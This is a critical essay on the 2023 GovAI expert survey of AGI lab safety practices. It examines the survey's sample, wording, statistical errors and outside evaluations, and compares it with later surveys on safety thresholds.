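# The 2023 expert survey on AGI safety best practices: limitations and criticisms

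## What did the survey ask, and what did it report?

In spring 2023, seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation, surveyed experts on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do to reduce risk. They invited 92 people, and 51 responded. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports as its main finding that respondents agreed, on average, with each of the survey's 50 recommendations. The significance of that finding depends on who responded and exactly what they agreed to.

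Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler, Markus Anderljung, David McCaffary, Lennart Heim, Emma Bluemke and Ben Garfinkel wrote the paper jointly, so its opinions belong to all seven rather than to any one of them. The respondents do not speak for their employers. Thirty-three of them let the authors print their names, but the authors did not send them the manuscript before publication, so being listed does not mean that they endorse the conclusions.

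### Why the authors ran it

By the time of the survey, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said they meant to build AGI, and powerful new models were reaching millions of people through everyday software. Governments had begun to take an interest. On 4 May 2023, while the survey was still open, US Vice President Kamala Harris invited the heads of these and other AI companies to the White House to discuss risks. The companies had taken some safety measures of their own, but the authors believed that no agreed best practices existed yet. They wanted to learn which practices already had wide support among experts and which needed more work. They also hoped that such practices would later become part of formal standards and then law.

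The questionnaire opened by defining its terms. AGI meant AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The authors admit that this is vague, and they took no position on whether or when anyone would build AGI. An "AGI lab" was an organisation with the stated goal of building AGI, but the authors also included Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research. A "practice" was an internal policy, process or organisational structure at one of these companies intended to reduce risk.

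### The questionnaire

The authors drew their 50 statements from what individual labs already did or had said they would do, from proposals in the literature, and from conversations with experts and colleagues. Nearly all the statements begin with "AGI labs should" or similar wording. One reads "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." Another, much more demanding, reads "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected." The topics range from model training to background checks on board members.

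Respondents rated each statement on a five-point Likert scale, which the authors converted to numbers: -2 for "strongly disagree", -1 for "somewhat disagree", 0 for "neither agree nor disagree", 1 for "somewhat agree" and 2 for "strongly agree". They could also answer "I don't know". A statement's mean agreement is the average of the numerical scores, excluding "I don't know" answers. The percentage of people who agreed includes those answers in the total, so a statement that many respondents answered with "I don't know" can have a high mean agreement but a low percentage of agreement.

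Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 optional. All 51 respondents rated the compulsory ones, and between 36 and 39 people rated each optional one. (The paper's appendix marks only 19 statements as optional. The twentieth must be the one recommending a chief risk officer, which 38 people answered; with it, the individual counts add up to the paper's total of 2,285 ratings.)

The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. Each person rated about 45 statements on average, which at that pace leaves less than 15 seconds for each, even if the questions about gender and workplace took no time. Respondents could rate a familiar idea that quickly, but they could hardly think through an unfamiliar one. The survey did not ask people to explain their ratings. In the only substantive open question, they could name practices missing from the list.

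The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023. The authors sent reminder emails and held an online workshop for the same 92 people on 5 May, where they reminded the 21 who attended about the survey. The response rate was 55.4%, which the authors describe as high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers. They registered their analysis plan in advance and published the code and ratings, but withheld the demographic data and written answers because these might have identified people in such a small group.

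### The results

On average, 85.2% of those who answered a statement agreed with it, either somewhat or strongly, and 4.6% disagreed. The mean agreement score was 1.39, where 1 means "somewhat agree" and 2 means "strongly agree". A majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 statements, and a majority strongly agreed with 28.

Seven statements reached 98%, which in a group of this size means 50 people out of 51. They recommend:

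- assessing risks before deployment
- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- third-party model audits, in which an independent organisation examines a model
- safety restrictions on how people can use a model
- red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses
- monitoring deployed systems and their uses
- reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it

Seven statements each had the agreement of 50 of the 51 respondents. For risk assessments, dangerous capability tests and safety restrictions, the remaining answer was neutral or "I don't know". One respondent disagreed with each of the other four statements.

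The table lists some of the most popular statements, the five with the lowest mean agreement, and one on enterprise risk management that many respondents could not rate.

| Practice | Answers | Agreed | Disagreed | "I don't know" | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 51 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.90 |
| Dangerous capabilities evaluations | 51 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.88 |
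| Third-party model audits | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.80 |
| Pausing training of dangerous models | 51 | 92.2% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 1.61 |
| Enterprise risk management | 51 | 56.9% | 5.9% | 25.5% | 1.00 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 51 | 72.5% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.90 |
| Notify affected parties | 36 | 55.6% | 5.6% | 22.2% | 0.89 |
| Inter-lab scrutiny | 39 | 59.0% | 15.4% | 17.9% | 0.72 |
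| Avoid capabilities jumps | 37 | 56.8% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 0.64 |
| Notify other labs | 38 | 42.1% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 0.44 |

The last row, which says that labs should tell other labs before they deploy a powerful model, is the only statement without a majority. Of the 38 people who answered, 4 strongly agreed, 12 somewhat agreed, 11 were neutral, 4 somewhat disagreed, 1 strongly disagreed and 6 did not know. Excluding those six, the ratings sum to 14 over 32 people, a mean of 0.44. The paper reports that participants on average agreed with every statement, but this means only that every mean was above zero, which can happen even when fewer than half of respondents agree, as with this statement.

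"Avoid capabilities jumps" drew the most disagreement, though only 6 of 37 people disagreed. Under it, labs would not deploy any model much more capable than existing ones, which would constrain the business of a leading company. The other four statements at the bottom all involve telling outsiders about a model before its release or, in the case of inter-lab scrutiny, letting researchers from competing labs examine it. The authors suggest that respondents may have thought it unfeasible for labs to notify one another, but argue that it may be more feasible than it looks, since OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day. This is thin evidence, and the authors acknowledge that the timing may have been a coincidence.

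A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risk. The authors concluded that many of these respondents had never come across the term.

Respondents also proposed 50 further practices, including protection for whistleblowers and openness about where training data comes from. Some were variations on statements already in the survey, and only two came from more than one person. The authors take this as a sign that even their own long list would not be enough for good governance.

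### What the authors wanted done with the results

"Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance" recommended that labs check the list for practices they had not yet adopted, which it called a gap analysis. It singled out third-party model audits, which some labs had promised and should now carry out, and the question of what a lab should do once it finds a dangerous capability. It also urged labs to improve their risk governance, for instance by appointing a chief risk officer and setting up a board risk committee.

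They offered the same results to governments. Legislators and regulators in the United States could use them to decide which measures to prioritize. In Europe, the results could inform the debate on how the AI Act, then still a proposal, should treat general-purpose AI. In Britain, they could inform the drafting of regulations that the government had announced. The authors also had specific projects in mind for standard-setting bodies, including the effort to adapt the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework to general-purpose AI, and the European standards that CEN and CENELEC were preparing for the AI Act.

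The survey supports regulation less directly than it supports a gap analysis. Its statements all concern what labs should do, not whether the law should require it. Someone who thinks labs should commission outside audits may well oppose a law requiring them, and the survey does not distinguish that person from someone who wants the law.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues published *New Survey*, their summary for GovAI's website, on 5 June 2023. It describes the support for many of the practices as "overwhelming". It mentions that the sample has limitations but refers readers to the full paper for them, so anyone who read only the summary would have learned of the consensus but few of the reservations.

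### The Unjournal's evaluations

The main outside review came two years later from The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research but does not publish papers itself. According to its guide for reviewers, *Evaluation ('refereeing')*, The Unjournal pays its evaluators, checks them for conflicts of interest and lets them remain anonymous. It gives the authors two weeks to respond before it posts anything.

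Lorenzo Pacchiardi and David Reinstein managed the evaluation process for the GovAI paper and commissioned two anonymous evaluations. According to their *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (27 May 2025), both evaluators rated the paper highly and found it valuable for policy and for discussions of AI safety. In the abstract of The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the first evaluator called the paper "insightful and policy-relevant", but had reservations about the choice of respondents and about treating agreement in principle as a guide to what would happen in practice. The evaluator also credited the survey with finding support across governments, which is generous because the paper breaks down its results only for labs, academia and civil society.

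The second evaluation needs a little more care because Pacchiardi and Reinstein disclose that it involved a minor conflict of interest, and because it went through a separate "applied and policy stream". According to The Unjournal's *"Applied and Policy" Track*, this stream is for influential work that may never go to an academic journal. Its evaluators judge whether a piece is credible and useful, but do not compare it with what journals of a given rank would accept.

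The praise for the GovAI survey seems to have been ordinary by The Unjournal's standards. The Unjournal asks its evaluators for percentiles. *Unjournal data update* (Reinstein, 2025) explains that a score of 70 means a paper is better than 70% of the serious research in its area that the evaluator has encountered in the last three years. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares human ratings with those of an AI model for 45 papers that The Unjournal had evaluated, and the GovAI survey ranks 31st of these by average human rating. That rank is still compatible with a good score, because The Unjournal picks papers that it expects to matter. The ranking is also weak evidence, since most of the papers have only two raters and one of the survey's two worked in the applied stream.

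Schuett and his co-authors do not appear to have replied. The list of evaluations that The Unjournal had issued by July 2026 includes author responses for several other papers but none for theirs. Their silence doesn't mean much, because most evaluated papers get no formal reply. Klotzbücher and colleagues count 16 replies among 57 evaluated papers.

The paper says its findings suggest that labs need to improve their risk management. One evaluator, quoted by Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025) in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, was willing to accept this claim but could not see how it followed from the results. The objection is fair. The survey measured what experts think labs should do, but a gap analysis also requires information about what labs are doing, and for that the authors relied on what the companies had made public.

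That post drew little response on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. It received a score of 9 and a comment from Reinstein himself, who wanted someone to run a similar survey with more care over the sample and the questions.

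## Who answered, and whom do they speak for?

No one keeps a list of experts on AGI safety, so no one can draw a random sample of them. Schuett and colleagues built their own list in four steps. They started with sectors: AGI labs, academia, civil society (nonprofits and think tanks), and an "other" group of government, consulting firms and other technology companies. They then picked organisations within each sector and people within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by a person's publications and role. The 92 people are therefore a purposive sample, meaning that the researchers chose them for what they knew rather than at random.

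When choosing whom to invite, the authors also considered whether people would be available and willing to take part. This was practical, but it makes the 55.4% response rate less impressive.

### What the authors concede

The survey's authors acknowledge that 51 people is a small sample, especially for comparing groups, and that they probably missed some leading experts and leaned towards people they knew. Those who chose to answer may also differ from those who did not (self-selection bias). Most people on the invitation list had a record in AGI safety and governance. The authors suggest that later surveys add safety engineers, social scientists who study technology and organisations, specialists in human-computer interaction, people from aviation and nuclear power, and early-career researchers.

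Some of the 33 respondents who agreed to be listed had close ties to the survey's authors. Robert Trager worked at GovAI itself. Shahar Avin, Allan Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Andrew Trask had co-written a 2020 report with Anderljung and Bluemke, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which the survey paper cites on third-party model audits. That report had dozens of authors, so those ties may be slight. Hannah Rose Kirk had a closer tie. She, Schuett and two others wrote the paper that the survey cites as the source for its statement on third-party governance audits. Anthony Barrett and Jessica Newman were working to adapt the NIST framework, an effort the survey's authors hoped to support.

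Some respondents were rating ideas they had already argued for in print, so their agreement adds little to what a reader of the literature would already know. This is not improper, since people in a small field work together.

The absence of some fields from the sample probably affected the answers too. Risk managers from aviation or nuclear power could have rated the statement on enterprise risk management, which a quarter of the respondents could not rate, and might have had firm views on whether such systems work.

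Schuett and his co-authors argue that a sample of 51 is less worrying than it sounds because the 92 people they invited include a large share of the leading experts in a relatively small field. This argument is reasonable if "the field" means AGI safety and governance as it stood in early 2023, but less reassuring if the question is what people who understand AI, or dangerous technologies in general, think companies should do. The title of the team's web summary includes the phrase "Broad Expert Consensus", which a reader could easily take to mean agreement among this wider group.

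*Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security, received almost the same number of responses (53) as the 2023 survey but makes more modest claims, presenting the responses as one piece of evidence among many. Larger samples are possible. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 166 participants.

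The first evaluator for The Unjournal raised a related objection, that the sample may contain too many "safety-minded respondents". If the authors chose people partly because they work on reducing AI risk, that choice partly explains the strong support for measures to reduce it. The named list partly supports this objection. It includes Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, who had written about the strategy of Google DeepMind's alignment team, and two people from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. It also includes people who are not safety insiders by profession, such as the Harvard law professor Noah Feldman.

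The objection matters more for some statements than for others. It is hard to imagine a group of AI specialists opposing risk assessments before a model's release. But while 43 of 51 respondents agreed that labs should not open-source powerful models unless they can show that doing so is safe, many developers of open models would reject that burden of proof. Surveying more of them would probably have produced a lower figure.

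### Half of the respondents worked at AGI labs

The paper understates the share of respondents from AGI labs, giving it as 43.9%. It divides the 25 lab respondents by 57, which is the number of sector choices, including three of "prefer not to say". But respondents could choose more than one sector, and there were only 51 of them, so the share is 49%, or 52% of the 48 who named a sector. (The table of respondents by gender does divide by 51.) The first evaluator was worried about the sample partly because over 40% of it came from labs, and the correct figure strengthens that concern.

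| Sector | Times chosen | Share of choices, as published | Share of 51 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI lab | 25 | 43.9% | 49.0% |
| Academia | 13 | 22.8% | 25.5% |
| Nonprofit organisation | 7 | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| Think tank | 6 | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Other tech company | 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Consulting firm | 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Other | 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Government | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Prefer not to say | 3 | 5.3% | 5.9% |

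No respondent gave government as their sector. The paper says that its final sample represented every sector selected at the start, but this is true only because the authors had grouped government with consulting firms and other technology companies. The first evaluator's remark about support across governments therefore has no basis in the data, and Pacchiardi and Reinstein repeat it in their summary.

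Eleven of the 33 named respondents gave Google DeepMind as their employer, so DeepMind supplied at least a fifth of the whole sample. One gave Anthropic, and none gave OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. But 25 respondents in all said that they worked at a lab, so roughly 13 of the 18 unnamed respondents probably did, and they could have come from any of these five companies, including the three missing from the list. Every university and institute on the list is in Britain, the United States or Canada, but the unnamed respondents may have worked elsewhere.

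The 25 respondents from labs are also not typical of their companies' employees. The authors chose people for their knowledge of safety and governance, so a lab's product managers and sales staff were unlikely to be invited.

### The 41 who did not answer

Suppose that the only aim is to know what the 92 invited people thought. Even then, 41 of them gave no answer, and the effect of their silence can be bounded exactly. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, do this for election polls. The share of the whole group that agrees is

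share among respondents × response rate + share among non-respondents × non-response rate.

Of the 51 respondents, 50 agreed with third-party model audits, but the views of the 41 people who did not respond are unknown. Support among all 92 could be anywhere from 54% (50 of 92), if none of the non-respondents would have agreed, to 99% (91 of 92), if all of them would have. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the people who did not respond.

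An ordinary confidence interval would look far more precise, running from about 90% to nearly 100% for 50 out of 51. The paper prints 95% intervals like this around the mean agreement for each statement. But such an interval describes how much a result would vary if researchers drew many random samples from the same population. The GovAI survey did not use a random sample, and the people who did not reply had their own reasons. As Dominitz and Manski point out, the usual margin of error covers only random sampling error, not response bias. Having more respondents reduces sampling error but does not correct response bias.

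When nothing is known about non-respondents, they recommend using the midpoint of the range as the estimate. For audits this is 77%, with a total margin of error of 22 percentage points. That margin is smaller than those of some famous polls. In a New York Times/Siena poll from the summer of 2024, 1,532 of the more than 113,000 voters called took part. The newspaper reported a margin of error of 2.8 points, but the formula gives a total margin of about 49.

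The low end of the range, 54%, is unrealistic because it would require all 41 people who didn't respond, each chosen for their work on AI safety, to be opposed to outside audits, neutral or unsure. If three quarters of them would have agreed, support among all 92 experts would be about 88%. Still, the bounds show that 16 of the 30 compulsory statements would have majority support even if no nonrespondent agreed, because at least 47 respondents agreed with each. These statements cover risk assessments, red teaming and even pausing the training of dangerous models.

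None of the 20 optional statements can pass this test, since at most 39 people rated any of them. The share of invited experts who agreed that labs should notify other labs before deployment could be anywhere from 17% to 76%, so the survey doesn't show whether most of them were for or against it.

Of the 92 people invited, 41 did not respond. The paper does not report how many of the 92 came from each sector, so we cannot tell whether lab staff were keener to respond than academics. Some people were presumably busy, and others may have disliked the exercise. A researcher who thinks that talk of AGI is hype has little reason to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, and if such people dropped out, the published levels of agreement are too high. The survey team sent extra reminders in the last three days to make the respondents more representative of the list, which helps with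 people who had missed the email but not with those who had read it and lost interest.

The responses put only wide bounds on the views of the 92 experts on the list, and they can't bound the views of the field as a whole, because no one knows how many experts the authors left off.

### Which way lab staff pull the results

Lab staff may have made the results more favorable to the labs. The paper's appendix allows a rough check by comparing the 25 lab respondents with 22 others from academia and civil society, leaving out the remaining four. The last column below shows what the mean agreement would be if lab staff were a quarter of the sample and the other group were the rest.

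| Statement | Lab staff | Everyone else | Published mean | Labs at a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Pausing training of dangerous models | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| Publish results of internal risk assessments | 1.65 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| Pre-registration of large training runs | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
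| Inter-lab scrutiny | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Avoid capabilities jumps | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

For state notification, the calculation is 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.75 × 1.23, or about 1.06. So the large number of lab staff seems to have lowered support for telling governments about new models. It did the same for registering large training runs with a government and for pausing. The published counts and standard errors show that all 22 people outside the labs agreed with pausing and that both respondents who disagreed worked at labs. The one person who disagreed with third-party model audits also worked at a lab.

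Lab staff were more supportive than other respondents of labs letting rivals examine their models, publishing their own risk assessments and holding back models far ahead of the competition. All three practices would burden a company, so self-interest does not explain the rest of the table. Perhaps lab staff trusted colleagues at other labs more than officials. They gave the higher mean rating on 28 of the 50 statements and the lower on 22.

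These gaps may be partly noise. After correcting for the number of tests, the authors found no statistically significant difference between sectors on any statement. Based on the published standard errors, only three of the 50 gaps between lab staff and everyone else are larger than two standard errors: pausing, state notification and inter-lab scrutiny. Chance alone would produce two or three gaps that large among 50. But with groups this small, the tests could also have missed a real difference.

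Reweighting leaves the main finding mostly intact. All 50 means stay above zero even if lab staff are excluded. The only exception is civil society taken alone, which on average neither agreed nor disagreed with notifying other labs (a mean of exactly 0.00, apparently from six people).

### Did lab staff agree more overall?

One of the paper's three key findings is that lab staff agreed with the practices more, on average (mean 1.54), than respondents from academia (1.16) or civil society (1.36). Schuett and colleagues suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. That would be encouraging if it were right, since lab staff would have to carry the practices out.

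The paper's own tables do not support it. They list each sector's mean for each of the 50 statements, and averaging these means gives quite different figures.

| Sector | Mean in the text | Average of the 50 means in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| AGI labs | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Academia | 1.16 | 1.45 |
| Civil society | 1.36 | 1.34 |

On these figures, academics agreed slightly more than lab staff, whereas according to the paper's text they agreed least by a clear margin. The mismatch is not explained by the use of a simple average, which gives every statement the same weight however many people rated it. Weighting each statement by its number of ratings gives an average of 1.44 for both lab staff and everyone else.

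The text of Schuett and colleagues' paper lists 13 academics and 13 people from civil society, while its table has 11 of each, probably because some people ticked two sectors and were put in only one. That could shift the averages for those two groups, but it cannot explain the gap for labs, which have 25 respondents in both places. The paper does not explain the mismatch.

The paper also reports an impossible result from its significance test, a Mann-Whitney U of 325,295 for a comparison of 25 lab staff with 13 academics. The test takes every possible pair of one member from each group and counts how often the first group's member has the higher score, with ties counting as half. There are 25 × 13 = 325 such pairs, so U cannot be larger than 325.

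A number that size is possible only if the authors entered every rating as though it came from a different person. Twenty-five people rating 50 statements produce up to 1,250 ratings, and 13 people produce up to 650. But one person's ratings are related, since someone who tends to tick "strongly agree" will do it repeatedly. If any two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, 45 ratings from that person would give about as much information about the group's average as five ratings from five different people. Treating them as 45 independent ratings makes the sample look about ten times larger than it is, so small differences appear highly significant. The reported p-values, all below 0.001, therefore cannot be trusted.

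The reported U for the comparison between labs and civil society is 1,106,715, but the maximum possible is 812,500 (1,250 × 650), even if every rating is counted separately. Pooling the ratings cannot produce the reported U, so there must be a further error in the data, the calculation or the reporting.

The authors warn that significance tests on so few people can be "capricious", and they dropped their planned regressions on sector and gender because the sample was too small. They also ran a cluster analysis to look for groups of respondents with similar answers, and found no clearly separate ones. But the paper still lists the claim about lab staff among the key findings on its opening pages, and the published tables give no good reason to believe it.

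## What does agreement with a broad statement show?

Many of the survey's statements are loose enough for people with opposing views to agree with them, and a perfectly representative sample would not have fixed this. Fifteen of the 50 statements refer to "powerful" models, but the questionnaire did not define the word. One respondent may have been thinking of GPT-4 and another of a far more capable model.

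### Three statements taken apart

Forty-seven of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. To turn this into a policy, a lab would have to decide which capabilities count and what test results would make them dangerous enough. It would also have to settle who makes that decision (its own engineers, its board, an outside evaluator or a government), whether the pause covers one model or all of its work, and what must happen before work resumes. A pause costs money and may let a competitor take the lead, and the statement sets no limit on the losses a lab should accept. Someone who would have paused in 2023 and someone who expects no model in the next 20 years to warrant a pause could both sincerely agree with it. Schuett and colleagues call it an open question whether labs could coordinate a pause.

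The statement on safety restrictions is even harder to reject, because it requires only "appropriate" ones. Fifty people agreed and nobody disagreed. The statement's examples are limits on who can use a model, how they can use it and whether the model can access the internet. A lab could comply by banning a few uses or by admitting only customers it has vetted. The lab also seems to decide what is appropriate, although it loses customers if it is too strict, and the statement doesn't specify when restrictions should tighten or loosen. Under another, more definite statement, labs should run know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, before letting anyone use a powerful model. None of the 38 people who rated that statement disagreed, but only 45% strongly agreed, compared with 82% for appropriate restrictions.

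The third example is the statement that labs should "strongly consider" releasing powerful models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send requests to a model without getting a copy of it. A lab that considered this for a month and then let everyone download the model would have complied. The statement also doesn't specify how long the restriction should last, who should review it, or how to weigh the needs of researchers who need a copy of the model to study it. "Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance" concedes that the statement should have said simply that labs should do this, and that support, at 76.5%, might then have been even lower.

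More detail would probably have reduced support for other statements too, and the survey's own data give some idea of how much. No respondent disagreed that labs should assess risks before deploying a powerful model, but seven disagreed with a separate statement that labs should repeat the assessment for significant updates to a model already in use. All 51 respondents rated both statements, and only one did not agree with the first, so at least six people supported risk assessments in general but rejected this fairly modest application. They may have had good reasons, since repeating a full assessment after every round of extra training could be slow and expensive, but they could ignore those drawbacks when rating the general statement.

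### Why agreeing was easy

Respondents had about 15 seconds for each rating, which is hardly enough time to notice what a statement leaves unspecified. Agreeing with a statement also almost always meant favoring more caution, scrutiny or disclosure. The survey included no statement that, for instance, a lab may release a model before its outside auditors have finished.

This format is prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever its content. Haste, tiredness and politeness can encourage it. Survey designers often try to reduce it by reversing some of the statements, so that anyone who agrees out of habit contradicts themselves. They can also ask people to choose between alternatives. The 2023 survey did neither, so its results cannot be used to distinguish respondents who agreed out of habit from those who held the view.

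Still, acquiescence probably doesn't explain most of the result. Even if only "strongly agree" reflected a real opinion, twenty-eight statements would still have majority support, including the one on pausing. Acquiescence also distorts the ranking less than the overall level of agreement, because it raises the scores of good and bad ideas alike. Respondents did distinguish between statements, rating risk assessments far above notifying other labs.

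### "A feature, not a bug"

Schuett and his co-authors suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, and called the high level of agreement "a feature, not a bug". In their view, a field can first find out which ideas have broad support and then work out the details. This is a sensible way to begin, because if they had asked about 50 detailed policies, it would have been unclear whether a respondent who rejected one objected to the whole idea or only to a detail. However, the results can suggest which topics deserve more work, but cannot show that experts would support any particular version of a practice.

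Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not ask for reasons, so they cannot tell whether people agreed with a practice because they thought it would work, because it seemed harmless, or because labs were already doing it. They acknowledge that they did not give dates either, so some respondents may have read a statement as a demand for action now, and others as a plan for the next three to five years or for whenever AGI gets close. For some practices, the date largely determines how demanding the policy is. Forty-five respondents agreed that labs' information security should keep pace with their models and "eventually" match that of intelligence agencies, which would be an enormous project if it were due in a year.

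The authors' defence of abstraction is hard to reconcile with their discussion of deployment, because they suggest that generality raised agreement across the survey but lowered it for some deployment statements. Respondents rated staged deployment (a mean of 1.33), limits on open-sourcing (1.25) and API-only release (1.19) well below safety restrictions (1.80). The authors suspect that the lower-rated statements were "too general", since the right strategy depends on the circumstances.

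Both could be true, because the statements are general in different ways. "Appropriate safety restrictions" doesn't specify the restrictions, so each respondent can assume the ones they prefer. The statement on staged deployment names a method and applies it to every powerful model, so anyone who can think of an exception has a reason to disagree. "Too sweeping" would describe it better than "too general". But without respondents' reasons, this explanation is as untested as the one in the paper.

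### What the "I don't know" answers hide

Among the 38 respondents who rated enterprise risk management, 76% agreed with it. The overall figure is lower, at 56.9%, because it includes the quarter of respondents who answered "I don't know". Excluding those answers also raises the agreement rate for the other four statements that many people could not rate.

| Practice | Answers | "I don't know" | Agreed, of all who answered | Agreed, of those who gave a rating |
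|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise risk management | 51 | 13 | 56.9% | 76.3% |
| Notify affected parties | 36 | 8 | 55.6% | 71.4% |
| Inter-lab scrutiny | 39 | 7 | 59.0% | 71.9% |
| Security standards | 51 | 7 | 78.4% | 90.9% |
| Notify other labs | 38 | 6 | 42.1% | 50.0% |

The lower percentage is the share of all respondents who supported a practice, while the higher one is closer to the level of support among those who felt able to judge it. Notifying other labs lacks majority support by either measure.

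The authors partly blame their own wording for the result on enterprise risk management. They gave two frameworks as examples, NIST's and the international standard ISO 31000, and suspect many respondents knew neither. They also think the examples in the statement on security standards may have been too specific.

An "I don't know" option works well for detecting unfamiliar terms but not vague ones. No respondent chose it for the statement about appropriate safety restrictions, whose words are all familiar, even though respondents could not have known which restrictions they were endorsing. A low rate of "I don't know" answers therefore doesn't show that a statement was clear.

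### The evaluators' objections

The Unjournal's second evaluator questioned where the statements came from. Some were based on what labs already did or planned to do, and about half of the people in the sample worked at labs, so agreement from lab staff would not be surprising.

There is some evidence for this. According to the paper, labs already conducted red teaming and pre-deployment risk assessments and were working on tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had announced plans for outside audits. All four practices are among the five with the highest mean agreement. Labs did not appear to have board risk committees, chief risk officers or internal audit teams, and the statements about these had mean agreement between 1.29 and 1.39.

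Loyalty to an employer cannot fully explain the high ratings, though, because academics and people from civil society rated the same four practices about as highly as lab staff did. Labs may have started with the practices that hardly anyone opposes. The evaluator wanted explicit criteria for including or excluding a statement. A published source for each statement would also have helped, because the paper gives only a few examples of where statements came from, and readers cannot check whether those taken from labs drew more agreement overall.

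The Unjournal's other evaluator, who doubted that agreement in principle predicts practice, was more concerned about trade-offs and asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed releases. The survey cannot show this because respondents rated one statement at a time and could strongly agree with all 50 without having to account for a lab's limited staff, money and time.

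Experts on the invitation list were aware of such costs. When the survey team asked workshop participants what stood in the way of best practices, some said that labs might sacrifice profit for safety only if their rivals did the same, or might race ahead for fear that someone less responsible would build AGI first. Others said that antitrust law could make cooperation between labs risky, and that a lab's disclosures could be used against it in court. The questionnaire, which had opened nine days before the workshop, had no place to record these concerns.

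Pollsters have since included trade-offs in their questions to the public. In March 2025, Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found that 62% of US voters wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules. *The AI Safety Majority*, a 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, had 1,007 likely voters choose between two policies at a time. Required safeguards won all six of the comparisons that included them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint design, in which people compare two packages that differ in several respects at once. For example, one proposed regulation might aim at safety and come from government, while the other aimed at innovation and came from technology firms.

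These polls suggest that voters, at least, can still support caution when the question mentions a drawback. But "slows innovation" is vague. A version for experts could ask whether they would still want an outside audit if it delayed a release by six weeks, and then by six months.

One evaluator complained that the paper's conclusion about poor risk management does not follow from its results, and the paper's own ranking gives this complaint some support. The authors urged labs to consider a board risk committee, a chief risk officer, an internal audit function and an enterprise risk management framework. These practices ranked 26th, 27th, 36th and 44th out of 50 by mean agreement. Most respondents who rated them supported them, so the advice does not contradict the survey. But it is based more on the authors' view that labs lacked these structures than on unusually strong support from respondents.

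### Have later surveys done better?

Schuett and his co-authors wanted future surveys to use larger and more systematic samples, ask experts for their reasons, and involve the public. The 2025 survey on thresholds, which Schuett led with a different team, comes closest to meeting these aims. A threshold here is a point set in advance at which a company must take further measures, such as a level of capability that calls for extra safeguards.

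The team invited 379 people, of whom 166 (43.8%) took part. Of those invited, 268 belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the other 111 were AI researchers from outside it. About 24% of respondents worked in the public sector. The questionnaire contained 98 statements grouped under 13 questions, all of them optional, and respondents could explain their answers. Many dropped out along the way: the first question drew about 160 answers per statement and the last about 113. (The paper's flow chart shows 116 people who finished and 55 who did not, which makes 171 rather than 166.)

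The team also ran a public consultation with six open-ended questions. The 45 participants together recommended 79 publications and other resources on thresholds, so they were not representative of the public.

Experts in this field evidently do disagree with statements when they have reason to. This survey gave respondents more to disagree with, and they firmly rejected the idea that companies alone should set thresholds (a mean of -1.43). They also leaned against having a single threshold for training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model (-0.53), and slightly towards having at least two (0.24). People who agreed out of habit would have supported both statements about training compute.

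Agreement was again strongest on general principles. Respondents wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (1.56) and governments can enforce (1.46), but their support for the proposed ways of setting them varied. They agreed that threat models, which describe how different risk factors might lead to harm, should inform thresholds based on a model's capabilities (1.05). Expert opinion, the practice of other industries and cost-benefit analysis each scored about 0.6 as ways to set thresholds defined by the probability and severity of harm, while the level of risk that people accept in everyday activities such as driving scored -0.02. The mean was 0.00 on whether crossing such a threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment.

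The example of pausing shows how much depends on the wording. The survey covered pausing in four ways, two of which used "red lines", defined as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards a company has in place.

| What respondents rated | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Companies should pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and they cannot put adequate safeguards in place | 0.83 |
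| Red lines should determine whether to pause development | 0.93 |
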